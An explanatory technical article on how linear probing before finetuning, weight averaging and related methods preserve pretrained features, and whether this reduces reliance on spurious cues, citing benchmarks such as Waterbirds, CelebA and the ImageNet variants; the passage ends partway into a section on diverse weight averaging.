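# Preserving pretrained features during finetuning to avoid reliance on spurious cues

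## Pretrained features, spurious cues and two kinds of shift

Pretraining trains a model on a large, general dataset, and finetuning then trains it further on a smaller dataset for one task. An image classifier might train first on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, or on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web, and then on a few thousand scans from one hospital. Finetuning takes much less computation than training from scratch and usually gives a more accurate model. A well-known weakness is that the finetuned model may come to depend on properties that predict the label only because of how the data was collected, and small datasets often contain such properties.

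Three families of methods try to prevent this by keeping the model close to what it learned in pretraining. They all assume that pretraining on varied data has already produced a good representation of the input, and that finetuning on a small, skewed dataset can damage it.

### Features, head and three ways to use a pretrained model

In a neural network that classifies images, all layers but the last turn the image into a list of numbers called features. For each class, the last layer, called the head, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products. The network predicts the class with the highest total. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, write these totals as f(x) = g(x)ᵀW, where g(x) is the vector of features for the image x and W is a grid of weights with one row per feature and one column per class. Pretrained features are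 the values of g(x) before training on the new task changes g.

Linear probing trains only W and leaves g frozen, so the features stay the same and the new data change only the weight given to each one. Full finetuning trains both g and W. It typically gives higher accuracy than the alternatives on test data from the same source as the finetuning data, as Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) note in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*. Zero-shot use involves no training on the new task, but it requires a model that accepts a description of the classes in words.

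The best-known model of that sort is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on pairs of images and captions from the web. Training made the features of each image more similar to those of its own caption and less similar to those of other captions. To classify birds with CLIP, one writes a caption for every class, such as "a photo of a pelican", runs the captions through the text encoder and picks the class whose caption best matches the image. Wortsman and colleagues point out that this method also uses a linear head, with the text features of the captions as the columns of W. A zero-shot CLIP model and a linear probe on CLIP can therefore share an image encoder and differ only in the head. The zero-shot head is computed from the captions, while the probe's head is learned from labelled images of the new task and can reflect accidental patterns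 in them.

### Spurious cues and core features

A core feature is a property of the input that determines the label wherever people use the model, such as the shape of the bill and feet for a bird classifier. A spurious cue is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but not in general, such as the scenery behind the bird.

Ordinary datasets contain spurious cues that nobody planted. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) notes that most ImageNet pictures labeled "butterfly" also show flowers, and that most pictures of a tench, a freshwater fish, also show the angler holding it. It also reports that networks for detecting pneumonia relied on metal tokens in the chest X-rays, which differed between hospitals, and neglected the signs of the disease. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks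 for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from text, a dataset of sentence pairs in which words like "never" and "nobody" occur so often in contradictions that a model can guess "contradiction" from the word alone.

Work on the problem goes by many names, including shortcut learning, simplicity bias, distributionally robust optimisation and invariant risk minimisation (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026). Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small, involuntary movements of its trainer.

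*The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey by Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024; journal version 2026, with Ye as first author), formally defines spurious correlation. Each training example has an input x, a label y and an attribute a that carries no real information about y. A spurious correlation is an association between y and a in the training set. The same attribute can occur with more than one label, so a model that infers the label from the attribute must get some examples wrong. In the usual example of cows on grass, the attribute is the grass, and the model fails when a cow stands in a desert or another animal stands on grass.

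Ordinary training does not discourage a model from using a spurious cue, because it minimises the average loss over the training examples and the attribute a does not appear in that average. If the attribute is easy to detect and agrees with the label 95% of the time, using it lowers the loss quickly, and afterwards only the few exceptions still push the model towards the core feature. Jiang and colleagues attribute spurious cues mostly to biased data selection, and add that several different rules usually fit a small dataset equally well. Networks tend to learn the simplest of these rules, which may be the one that uses the background.

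### In-support and out-of-support shift

In-distribution test data come from the same source as the finetuning data, and out-of-distribution test data come from a different source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish two situations that the term "out-of-distribution" covers, though researchers often report a single figure for out-of-distribution accuracy.

An in-support shift changes how often each kind of input occurs but introduces no new kinds. Suppose that 90% of the cats in the training photos are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, while in later photos 90% of the cats are outdoors and 90% of the dogs are indoors. The training data already included some outdoor cats and indoor dogs, so none of the later photos are of a new kind. But the accuracy of a model that used only the setting would fall from 90% to 10%.

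An out-of-support shift introduces inputs that the training data could not have contained. If all the training photos were taken during the day and the test photos at night, the lighting is new, but no correlation has reversed. A model might fail because the features it used to detect ears and fur do not work in dark images.

The two situations differ in what evidence the training data contains. The outdoor cats are evidence against the indoor rule, and a training procedure could in principle give them more weight. Daytime photos contain no evidence about night, so the model's predictions on night photos depend heavily on its pretrained features. If the pretraining data included many photos in poor light, those features may already be insensitive to lighting, and preserving them during finetuning could help the model classify night photos.

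The boundary between in-support and out-of-support shifts is not sharp. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define it by whether one could "reasonably" sample an input from the original data, and they note that natural shifts are seldom purely in-support. In a collection of sketches, for example, only a few look almost like photographs. The type of shift also depends on whether the training data contain exceptions to the cue. If every cat in the training data were indoors, an outdoor cat would be an unseen combination, and the same cue would pose an out-of-support problem. A cue that holds 95% of the time can therefore need a different remedy from one that always holds, even if the images look alike.

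### Waterbirds and CelebA

The standard test for reliance on backgrounds is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues built by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl are labeled "waterbird", and all other birds are labeled "landbird". The water scenes show oceans or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. The two labels and two kinds of background make four groups. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background and 5% on the other.

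| Group | Training images | Background rule |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | right |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | wrong |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | wrong |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | right |

The four counts appear in *ExMap* (2024). Sagawa and colleagues give the total of 4,795 and name waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56 images, and together with the 95% rule this settles which count belongs to which group. (The text of Kirichenko and colleagues pairs the same numbers with the groups in reverse order.)

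A rule that uses only the background, predicting "waterbird" whenever it contains water and "landbird" otherwise, is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. The 240 images it gets wrong make up all of two groups, where a group is a combination of label and cue. Its worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any group, is therefore zero. A rule that ignores the background and recognises 90% of the birds in every group has an average and a worst-group accuracy of 90%. The background rule's average accuracy on the training data is five points higher, so anyone choosing between the two by that measure would pick it.

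The test set splits each bird type evenly between the two backgrounds, as *Just Train Twice* (2021) also describes, so the background rule would get half of the test images right. Its published average on the test set would still be 95%, because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. In their experiments, an ordinarily finetuned network reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group, where the background rule would score 0%. All four combinations of bird and background occur in training, so the change from training set to test set is an in-support shift.

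In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and gender is a naturally occurring spurious cue. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Kirichenko and colleagues report that dark-haired women make up 44% of the data, dark-haired men 41%, blond women 14% and blond men 1%. Being a man is strong evidence of dark hair, but being a woman is only weak evidence of blond hair. Labeling every woman blond and every man dark-haired would be right only 55% of the time, so a model does better by combining gender with the hair features it can detect. Success on Waterbirds therefore does not guarantee success on CelebA, although both are evaluated by worst-group accuracy.

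### The ImageNet variants and effective robustness

Much of the evidence on finetuning comes from a different set of benchmarks, in which a model learns from ImageNet and then classifies pictures from a variant of it:

- ImageNet-V2 is a reproduction of the original test set from newly collected photographs, and it closely resembles the original.
- ImageNet-R contains renditions, such as paintings and sculptures, of objects from 200 of the classes.
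- ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs from 200 classes that a standard network, ResNet-50, gets wrong.
- ImageNet Sketch contains sketches in place of photographs.

None of these variants comes with a known cue and marked groups, so researchers can't compute worst-group accuracy as they do on Waterbirds. They report overall accuracy on each variant instead. That figure needs a correction, because a model with higher accuracy on ImageNet usually has higher accuracy on the variants too, whether or not it is less sensitive to the shift. For models trained only on ImageNet, plotting accuracy on a variant against accuracy on ImageNet, with suitably rescaled axes, gives points close to a straight line. Effective robustness is how far a model lies above that line. Wortsman and colleagues define it as the model's accuracy under shift minus β(accuracy in distribution), where β predicts shifted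 accuracy for models without pretraining on other data.

Suppose models trained from scratch that score 80% on ImageNet score about 60% on sketches, and those that score 85% on ImageNet score about 65% on sketches. A finetuned model that scores 80% on ImageNet and 70% on sketches has an effective robustness of ten points. A finetuned model that scores 85% and 65% has no effective robustness, although it beats the typical 80% model on both tests.

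Wortsman and colleagues reprint results from CLIP's developers in which the largest CLIP model scores 76.2% on ImageNet zero-shot and 85.4% after linear probing. Linear probing also raises accuracy on ImageNet-V2, from 70.1% to 75.9%, but lowers it on the other three variants, from 88.9% to 84.2% on ImageNet-R, from 60.2% to 57.4% on Sketch and from 77.2% to 75.3% on ImageNet-A. Because linear probing leaves the image encoder unchanged, these losses must come from the new head rather than from damage to the features. Preserving features perfectly therefore does not guarantee robustness, even on unfamiliar inputs, and any method that works through the features does not determine how the head will use them.

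Effective robustness and worst-group accuracy also measure different things. Effective robustness compares a model's average accuracy over all the shifted test images with that of other models with equal in-distribution accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is a single model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. A model could have high effective robustness on sketches and still classify every duck in a forest as a landbird.

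### What the three families hold fixed

Linear probing before finetuning (LP-FT) first trains only the head on the new task, with the features frozen, and then trains all the weights starting from that head. Weight averaging trains without freezing anything, then averages the weights of several models, sometimes including the zero-shot model, so that the result keeps what models with the same pretrained origin have in common. Penalty methods keep a fixed copy of the pretrained weights or features and add a loss term that grows as the model moves away from it.

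The argument for preserving pretrained features is simple when inputs are unfamiliar. Finetuning on daytime photos cannot teach a model about night, but pretraining may have, and finetuning should not erase what the model learned then.

It is harder to argue that preserving pretrained features helps against a spurious cue. Pretrained features describe the lake as well as the duck, and a method that preserves them preserves both. The head still learns from 4,795 images in which the background predicts the correct label 95% of the time. Preserving features might still help if full finetuning strengthens the features that carry the cue at the expense of those that describe the bird, since preventing this would at least leave the head a good core feature to use. Cohen-Wang and colleagues are sceptical, and offer the rule of thumb that pretraining helps with extrapolation but not with biases in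 the dataset. But their rule concerns pretraining in general, and the methods above exist because ordinary finetuning may waste part of what pretraining offers. The experiments need to test whether preserving features keeps a model from relying on a cue, or only helps it with inputs unlike any in its training data.

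## Linear probing before finetuning

LP-FT finetunes the whole model starting from a head trained by linear probing. It aims to combine the in-distribution accuracy of full finetuning with the intact pretrained features of linear probing. Some practitioners used LP-FT as a rule of thumb before Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) explained why it might help on unfamiliar inputs and tested it on ten distribution shifts in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*.

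Kumar and colleagues explain that full finetuning normally starts from a head with random or zero weights. The first predictions are therefore poor, and correcting them changes the features along with the head. Their analysis uses a linear model.

### How full finetuning distorts features

The model is f(x) = vᵀBx. The input x is a list of d numbers, B is a grid of weights that turns it into k features, and the head v turns the features into one prediction. B plays the part of the image encoder, and pretraining supplies its starting value B₀. With the training inputs as the rows of a matrix X and their labels in Y, the training loss is the squared error ‖XBᵀv − Y‖². Its gradient with respect to B is

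2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX.

Because X is the last factor, every row of this gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs. If a direction u is orthogonal to all of these inputs, then Xu = 0, so the gradient multiplied by u is also zero and no training step changes Bu, the features of an input that points along u. Training therefore changes features along directions that occur in the training data but not along directions orthogonal to them. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

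The uneven change is harmful because the model uses a single head for both the changed and unchanged features. Training fits the head to the changed features, since only those affect the training loss.

For example, suppose a model has two input numbers and one feature, with B₀ = (0.707, 0.707). Let the true weights be (1, 1), and let the training data be the single input (1, 0) with label 1. The pretrained feature is perfect, since multiplying it by 1.414 gives the true weights. Linear probing can change only v, and it fits the training input when 0.707v = 1. This gives v = 1.414 and overall weights vB = (1, 1), so the model is right for every input.

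Full finetuning from v = 0 also fits the training input, but reaches a different solution. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the second entry of B never changes because the training input's second entry is zero. Gradient flow also keeps v² − ‖B‖² constant, here at −1. If b is the first entry of B, then at the end of training vb = 1 and v² − b² = −0.5, which gives v = 0.884 and b = 1.132.

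| Method | Head v | Features B | Overall weights | Prediction on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 1.414 | (0.707, 0.707) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Full finetuning from v = 0 | 0.884 | (1.132, 0.707) | (1, 0.62) | 0.62 |
| LP-FT | 1.414 | (0.707, 0.707) | (1, 1) | 1 |

On the input (0, 1), the correct answer is 1, but the finetuned model predicts 0.62. Finetuning fit the training input partly by enlarging b, so the head grew less than it needed to for inputs along the other axis. Stopping early would only increase the error, because the head rises steadily from 0 to 0.884 during training and the prediction on (0, 1) rises with it from 0 to 0.62. LP-FT avoids the error because the probed head already fits the training input exactly. The term XBᵀv − Y is then zero, so the gradient is zero and the finetuning stage leaves the parameters unchanged.

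### The lower bound and the proof for LP-FT

Kumar and colleagues' Theorem 3.3 extends the example to many dimensions. It holds at every moment of full finetuning, not only at the end:

√L_ood ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ_max(R₀, S⊥) / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε ]

L_ood is the mean squared error on the shifted data, and w⋆ stands for the true weights. σ_min(Σ) measures how far the shifted inputs extend in their narrowest direction. S is the span of the training inputs (all their linear combinations), and S⊥ contains the directions orthogonal to S. R₀ contains the directions that the pretrained features depend on, and the cosine measures how far R₀ extends into S⊥. The last term, ε, is the error in the pretrained features.

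The guaranteed error depends on the starting head v₀ through φ, where φ² = |(v₀ᵀv⋆)² − (v⋆ᵀv⋆)²| and v⋆ is the ideal head. φ is zero when the two heads coincide. If the pretrained features are good and the starting head is poor, full finetuning must make errors outside the span of the training data, and the guaranteed error grows as the starting head gets worse.

The proof shows that if the head v starts far from v⋆, the model must do poorly on inputs in S or in S⊥. Features in S⊥ never change, so low error there requires v to move close to v⋆, which is a large change. But gradient flow ties changes in the head to changes in the features, as v² − ‖B‖² did in the example, so the features inside S would also change a great deal, and the model would then be wrong on inputs in S.

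The bound is not tight. In the example, when the shifted inputs extend equally in all directions, it guarantees a root-mean-square error of at least 0.24, while the actual error is 0.375. (Adding a third input number that has no effect makes the example meet the theorem's conditions and changes neither figure.) The formula also subtracts ε, so the bound guarantees nothing once the pretrained features are moderately wrong.

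Two further results compare full finetuning with linear probing. As the pretrained features approach perfection, the out-of-distribution error of probing becomes negligible relative to that of finetuning. In distribution, finetuning has lower error if the features are at all imperfect because, unlike probing, it can correct them for the training inputs.

The proof for LP-FT is much more limited. Proposition 3.7 assumes perfect pretrained features and shows that finetuning from a random head then has positive out-of-distribution error at all times, while finetuning from the probed head has none. As in the example, the probe leaves no training error, so the second stage changes nothing. LP-FT is of practical interest only when the second stage does change the model, and Kumar and colleagues could not prove an upper limit on its error in that case. They describe the proposition as a "first cut".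 The support for LP-FT on real networks is therefore experimental.

### Ten shifts

The experiments used six training datasets and ten shifted test sets. Living-17 contains images of 17 kinds of animal, and its bears are black bears and sloth bears in training but brown bears and polar bears in testing. Entity-30 has the same design with 30 broader categories. In DomainNet, the model trains on sketches and is tested on photographs, paintings and clip art. FMoW consists of satellite images, with North America for training and Africa and Europe for testing. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, has two shifted test sets, one of which (CIFAR-10.1) is a close reproduction of the original. For ImageNet, the test sets are its four usual variants.

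The DomainNet and ImageNet models started from CLIP, and the others started from networks pretrained on unlabeled images. Kumar and colleagues chose learning rates and stopping points by in-distribution accuracy and used the shifted data only for the final evaluation.

| Test data | Full finetuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to STL | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
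| Entity-30 | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Living-17 | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| DomainNet | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| FMoW | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| Average of all ten shifts | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| In-distribution average | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |

Linear probing beat full finetuning on eight of the ten shifts, losing only on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, the two test sets built to resemble the training data. Its average lead of about seven points comes mostly from DomainNet (24 points), ImageNet-R (18) and ImageNet-A (18). The models for all three started from CLIP, which was pretrained on web images in many styles. This fits the idea that preserved features help on inputs that pretraining covered but finetuning did not.

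LP-FT had the best average accuracy both in and out of distribution. Kumar and colleagues count it as matching or beating both linear probing and full finetuning on every shift, although its average on Entity-30 was 0.9 points below that of linear probing, a difference within the margin of error. Higher in-distribution accuracy does not fully explain LP-FT's advantage. At checkpoints where LP-FT and full finetuning both scored 97.2% on CIFAR-10, LP-FT scored 90.2% on STL, compared with 81.8% for full finetuning.

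Finetuning after linear probing can still reduce accuracy on shifted images. On Living-17 with a CLIP ResNet-50, probing alone reached 78.6% on these images, compared with 77.0% for LP-FT and 67.3% for full finetuning. The three methods ranked the same with a larger CLIP model.

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the linear explanation applies to deep networks. If full finetuning were only overfitting, stopping it at the right moment would close the gap with probing. They tuned both methods on the shifted test data, which no practitioner could do, and the average rose to 61.3% for finetuning and 67.1% for probing. The order changed only on FMoW, where finetuning reached 40.2% and probing 37.1%.

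The measured movement of the features fits the explanation less well. On Living-17, full finetuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The shifted images' features moved less, as expected, but they still moved almost 90% as far, whereas in the linear model, features at right angles to the training data do not move at all. On FMoW, the shifted images' features moved further than the in-distribution ones. Real images from a new source evidently share many directions with the training images. LP-FT moved both sets of features 17 to 19 times less than full finetuning did, a much larger difference than the one between in-distribution and shifted images.

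The result also depends, as the theory requires, on the quality of the pretrained features, which are worth preserving only if they are better than what finetuning would replace them with. Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 test with an older pretrained network whose ImageNet accuracy was ten points lower. Full finetuning then scored 71% on the shifted pictures and probing scored 66%, whereas probing had done better with the stronger network.

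*A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan, 2023) independently reproduced some of these results. On shifted DomainNet data, probing and LP-FT reached about 80% accuracy, and full finetuning about 45%. On the two shifts from CIFAR-10, however, full finetuning averaged 87.5% and LP-FT 86.8%. Kumar and colleagues' results on the same two shifts give nearly the same average for full finetuning, 87.4%, but a higher one for LP-FT, 92.1%. Tuning is a likely cause of this difference, since Trivedi and colleagues report that on DomainNet and Living-17, LP-FT worked acceptably only with very small learning rates and part of the network's normalisation frozen. They also found full finetuning more accurate than LP-FT on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, at 74.3% against 69.2%.

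### How long to probe, and how large the head grows

In the linear example, the probe removed all training error, so the second stage had no error to correct. Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, treat the error left after probing as a quantity that can be adjusted. They write each change in the features as a product of three factors: how strongly training on one input affects the features of another, a direction set by the head, and the gap between the correct label and the probability the model currently assigns, which they call energy. The average energy at the start of finetuning limits how far the features can move, although they describe this bound as loose. Longer probing lowers the energy and so preserves more of the pretrained features.

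Preserving pretrained features as much as possible turned out to be a poor rule. Ren and colleagues varied the number of probing epochs (passes through the data) before finetuning from 0 to 200 and chose the number that gave the highest validation accuracy.

| Task and pretraining | No probing | 200 epochs | Best number of epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, from unlabeled ImageNet | 77.0% | 84.9% | 86.8% |
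| Flowers, from CIFAR-10 | 60.7% | 44.0% | 63.7% |
| CIFAR-100, from unlabeled ImageNet | 80.4% | 83.7% | 83.8% |

Features learned from CIFAR-10's small images suit flower photographs poorly. Fully training the head on these features before finetuning lowered accuracy by almost 17 points, because finetuning then changed them too little. When the features were better matched to the task, long probing helped, and stopping it somewhat earlier sometimes helped more. Label smoothing also leaves room for the features to change. It trains the probe towards slightly uncertain labels, so some error remains when finetuning switches back to the true ones.

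All of these accuracies are in-distribution. Validation data from the same source as the training data contain the same spurious cue, so choosing how long to probe by validation accuracy would favour whatever length lets the model use the cue best.

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) gives a second reason why a probed head preserves features. It analyses finetuning with the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats a network as linear in its weights near the starting point. Under this approximation, the change in the features grows in proportion to the size of the head, while the resulting change in the class scores grows with the square of that size. A large head can therefore fit the training data with smaller changes to the features.

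Probing produces large heads. Tomihari and Sato finetuned RoBERTa-base, a language model, on tasks including RTE, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On RTE, the norm of the head, a measure of its overall size, was 0.78 before training, 0.78 after full finetuning and 31.0 after probing. When they rescaled the head by factors from 0.1 to 100 before finetuning, larger heads almost always led to smaller changes in the features. LP-FT thus protects pretrained features partly because its head is large, and a large head that relies on the wrong features would also protect them.

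The gains in accuracy were modest. On eight standard language tasks, LP-FT scored higher than full finetuning on five, lower on two and the same on one. The largest gain, from 81.4% to 84.6%, was on a test set of 57 examples, so it amounts to about two more correct answers. Linear probing alone was much worse on most tasks, scoring 57.7% on RTE compared with 74.7% for full finetuning, so keeping the features frozen was not a good substitute for finetuning. Tomihari and Sato report that LP-FT also outperformed full finetuning on out-of-distribution sentiment classification.

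The large head makes the model overconfident. On RTE, the largest gap between predicted and actual probability was 64 percentage points for LP-FT and 53 for full finetuning. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the class scores by a constant chosen on validation data, reduced these gaps to 14 and 26 points.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent work applies LP-FT to federated learning, in which many clients, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. Each client may then finetune the model for its own use. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) measured how much this finetuning changes the shared model's features, on DomainNet and on a collection of digit datasets. Full finetuning changed them a lot, and accuracy over all clients' data fell sharply, while LP-FT changed them less and kept that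 accuracy stable. LP-FT also did better when both methods had reached the same loss on the client's own data, so its advantage did not come simply from fitting that data less closely.

*Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports less favourable results. It found that when the new task has little data, training a whole vision transformer often lowers its performance noticeably, even after probing. This is not surprising, since Kumar and colleagues' smallest training sets had about 20,000 images. The theory attributes LP-FT's benefit to a good starting head, which a probe trained on a handful of images does not provide.

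The gradient argument is still in use. *Fine-Tuning without Distortion*, a 2022 workshop abstract, extended it to other methods that train only part of a model, such as its embedding layer. *FACT* (2026) applies it to active finetuning, where a program selects which examples people should label, and concludes that probing is usually the better choice there. The paper acknowledges that its linear analysis is a simplification and includes supporting experiments on deep networks.

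### Cues inside the training span

None of the ten distribution shifts that Kumar and colleagues tested isolates a known spurious cue. Some of the training sets surely contain such cues, but nobody labeled them, so a rise in accuracy could come from less reliance on a cue or from features that work better on new kinds of images.

The linear theory does not settle the matter either, because it leaves out how cues do harm. Its lower bound concerns errors outside the span of the training inputs. The comparison with probing also assumes a correctly specified task, in which one set of weights gives the exact label of every input, though Kumar and colleagues note that the lower bound itself does not need this assumption. Under that assumption, a model that fits enough training data is right about every input in the span, and full finetuning reaches such a fit. An in-support shift only changes how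 often inputs from the span occur, so the error of full finetuning would stay at zero, while probing with imperfect features would still make errors. Taken literally, the theory therefore implies that full finetuning is the better choice against an imperfect cue such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds.

Actual networks do not behave like this, since the one that Sagawa and colleagues finetuned in the ordinary way classified only 60% of its worst group correctly. A deep network can memorise the few training birds on the wrong background without learning a rule that carries over to other such birds.

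A perfect cue falls outside the theory for another reason. Suppose that one pretrained feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, a second does the same for water and land backgrounds, and the two agree in every training image. The correct weights are (1, 0). Linear probing and full finetuning from a zero head both end at (0.5, 0.5), because the two features are identical in the training data. Both models therefore predict 0, a tie, for a waterbird on land. Kumar and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that every combination of the pretrained features vary in the training data, whereas here the difference between the two features is always zero. LP-FT has no advantage in this example, since the features were perfect from the start and none of the three methods can identify the right one from the training data.

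Trivedi and colleagues tested reliance on a known cue by placing a handwritten digit next to each CIFAR-10 photograph. Each class had its own digit, such as "2" for birds. The photograph determined the label, and the digit matched it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. They then trained a network pretrained on ImageNet with each method. The test images used photographs from STL instead of CIFAR-10, with matching digits in one version and random digits in another. Because the change of photographs affects both versions, the difference in accuracy between them measures reliance on the digit.

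| Method | 95% agreement in training: matching / random digits | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 98.1% / 60.2% | 99.3% / 36.3% | 97.9% / 27.0% |
| Linear probing | 91.6% / 79.1% | 93.9% / 78.6% | 95.1% / 77.0% |
| LP-FT | 97.9% / 84.2% | 94.8% / 78.1% | 95.9% / 75.5% |

With random digits, LP-FT outperformed full finetuning by 24 points when the cue held 95% of the time and by more than 48 points when it always held. This is evidence that starting from a probed head can reduce reliance on a cue, including in the in-support case, where the linear theory does not predict this.

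LP-FT still relied on the cue. It lost between 14 and 20 points when the digits became random, slightly more than linear probing did. At 95% agreement, finetuning improved on the probe, from 79.1% to 84.2%. At 99% and 100%, it made the model slightly worse, which suggests that finetuning led the model to rely on the digit again when the data contained few or no exceptions.

The choice of cue probably favoured the methods that preserve features. A network pretrained on ImageNet learns a lot about animals and vehicles but little about handwritten digits, so a head on frozen features can use the photograph more easily than the digit, while full finetuning can learn a good digit detector. Features from ordinary photographs describe scenery well, so a head on frozen features could rely on a lake or a forest more easily than on a digit. The backgrounds in Waterbirds and the colour tints that researchers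 have added to ImageNet test LP-FT on other kinds of cue.

Trivedi and colleagues also point out that if the probe finds a simple cue that explains nearly all the labels, little training error remains, so the second stage gets almost no gradient towards more complex features. The mechanism in Proposition 3.7 preserves a head whether it is good or bad. The researchers therefore made the probing stage harder. One variant perturbs the features in the direction that most changes the prediction and penalises the change, a second perturbs them to make the model as uncertain as possible, and a third averages several heads that each use few features.

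In the digit test, these variants raised accuracy with random digits by at least two points over ordinary LP-FT. On real data, they made little difference on Living-17 but raised average accuracy on the CIFAR-10 shifts from 86.8% to between 88.5% and 89.0%. The variants changed the head from which finetuning began, but the features moved about as far from their pretrained values as under ordinary LP-FT, so Trivedi and colleagues do not attribute the gains to better preservation alone.

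## Averaging several finetuned models

Unlike LP-FT, weight averaging leaves finetuning itself unchanged and combines several finetuned copies of one pretrained model afterwards. Most people who finetune a model already have such copies. They must fix the learning rate, the number of epochs and other settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts. They usually do this by training with many combinations, keeping the model with the highest validation accuracy and deleting the rest. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged the models from such a sweep instead. If θᵢ stands for all the weights of the model finetuned with the i-th combination, and S for the set of models that go into the average, the "soup" has the weights

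θ_S = (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} θᵢ.

### The uniform and the greedy recipe

The uniform soup averages every model in the sweep, so a few bad runs can spoil it. The greedy soup leaves such runs out:

1. Rank the models by their accuracy on validation images.
2. Put the best one in the soup.
3. Average in the next model on the list. Keep it if the soup's validation accuracy stays the same or rises, and take it out again if the accuracy falls.
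4. Do the same for every remaining model.

The greedy soup cannot be less accurate than the best single model on the validation images, because it starts with that model. In the ImageNet experiments, these images were about 2% of the training set, so they came from the same source as the finetuning data.

For the main experiment, Wortsman and colleagues finetuned a CLIP model 72 times on ImageNet. Each run started from a head trained by linear probing and used a randomly chosen learning rate, weight decay, number of epochs, label smoothing and data augmentation. The greedy recipe kept five of the 72 models. The shifted test sets were the four usual ImageNet variants and ObjectNet, a photograph collection that its makers call "bias-controlled".

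| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Second-best single model | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Uniform soup | 80.0% | 51.5% |
| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.8% |
| Ensemble | 81.2% | 50.8% |

An ensemble runs all its members on each image and averages their class scores, so the compute it needs grows with the number of members. A soup takes no more compute to run than one model.

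Averaging helped much more on the shifted images than on ImageNet. The uniform soup was 0.4 points less accurate than the best single model on ImageNet but 3.6 points more accurate under shift, so higher in-distribution accuracy cannot explain the gain. The two best single models were half a point apart on ImageNet but four points apart on the shifted sets. Validation accuracy is evidently a poor predictor of how a particular run will do on unfamiliar images, and a soup's accuracy depends less on the choice of run.

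The gains were smaller where the single models were already very accurate. Wortsman and colleagues finetuned a much larger vision model, ViT-G, 58 times. A greedy soup of 14 of these raised ImageNet accuracy from 90.7% to 90.9%, a record at the time, and average accuracy under distribution shift from 84.4% to 85.0%. The improvement over the model with the best validation accuracy was statistically significant on every test set except ObjectNet, where a single model was significantly better than the soup. Gains were mostly below one point on text classification and were also modest for a model pretrained on a smaller image collection.

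### Why an average of weights can work

Averaging the weights of several models might not work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Wortsman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which pairs of networks started from the same random weights and trained on ImageNet with the images in a different order. Averaging the weights of two such networks produced a network that did no better than guessing.

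Models finetuned from the same pretrained weights usually end up in one basin, a region of weight space where the loss is low throughout. The loss then stays low along a straight line between two of them, a property called linear mode connectivity. High learning rates can carry a model out of the basin, which was the main reason uniform soups sometimes failed. Within the basin, averaging two models helped more when they were more diverse, meaning that their changes from the pretrained weights were closer to perpendicular.

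For two models with shares 1 − α and α, Wortsman and colleagues derive an approximate difference between the loss of the soup and that of the ensemble:

L_soup − L_ens ≈ ½α(1 − α) · [ −d²L_soup/dα² + β² E Var(Δf) ]

Here Δf is the difference between the two models' class scores, the variance is over classes drawn from the soup's predicted probabilities, and β is a scaling constant that corrects the soup's confidence. The second derivative is positive when the loss curves upwards along the line, as it does in a basin, which favours the soup. The variance always favours the ensemble, but it is small when the two models agree or the soup is confident.

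### Bias, variance, covariance and locality

Low loss along the line between finetuned models explains why averaging their weights does no harm. In *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) set out to explain why averaging helps under some distribution shifts and fails under others. Their method, DiWA, closely resembles a model soup. It finetunes one pretrained model in many independent runs with moderately different hyperparameters, then averages the weights of all the resulting models or a greedy selection of them.

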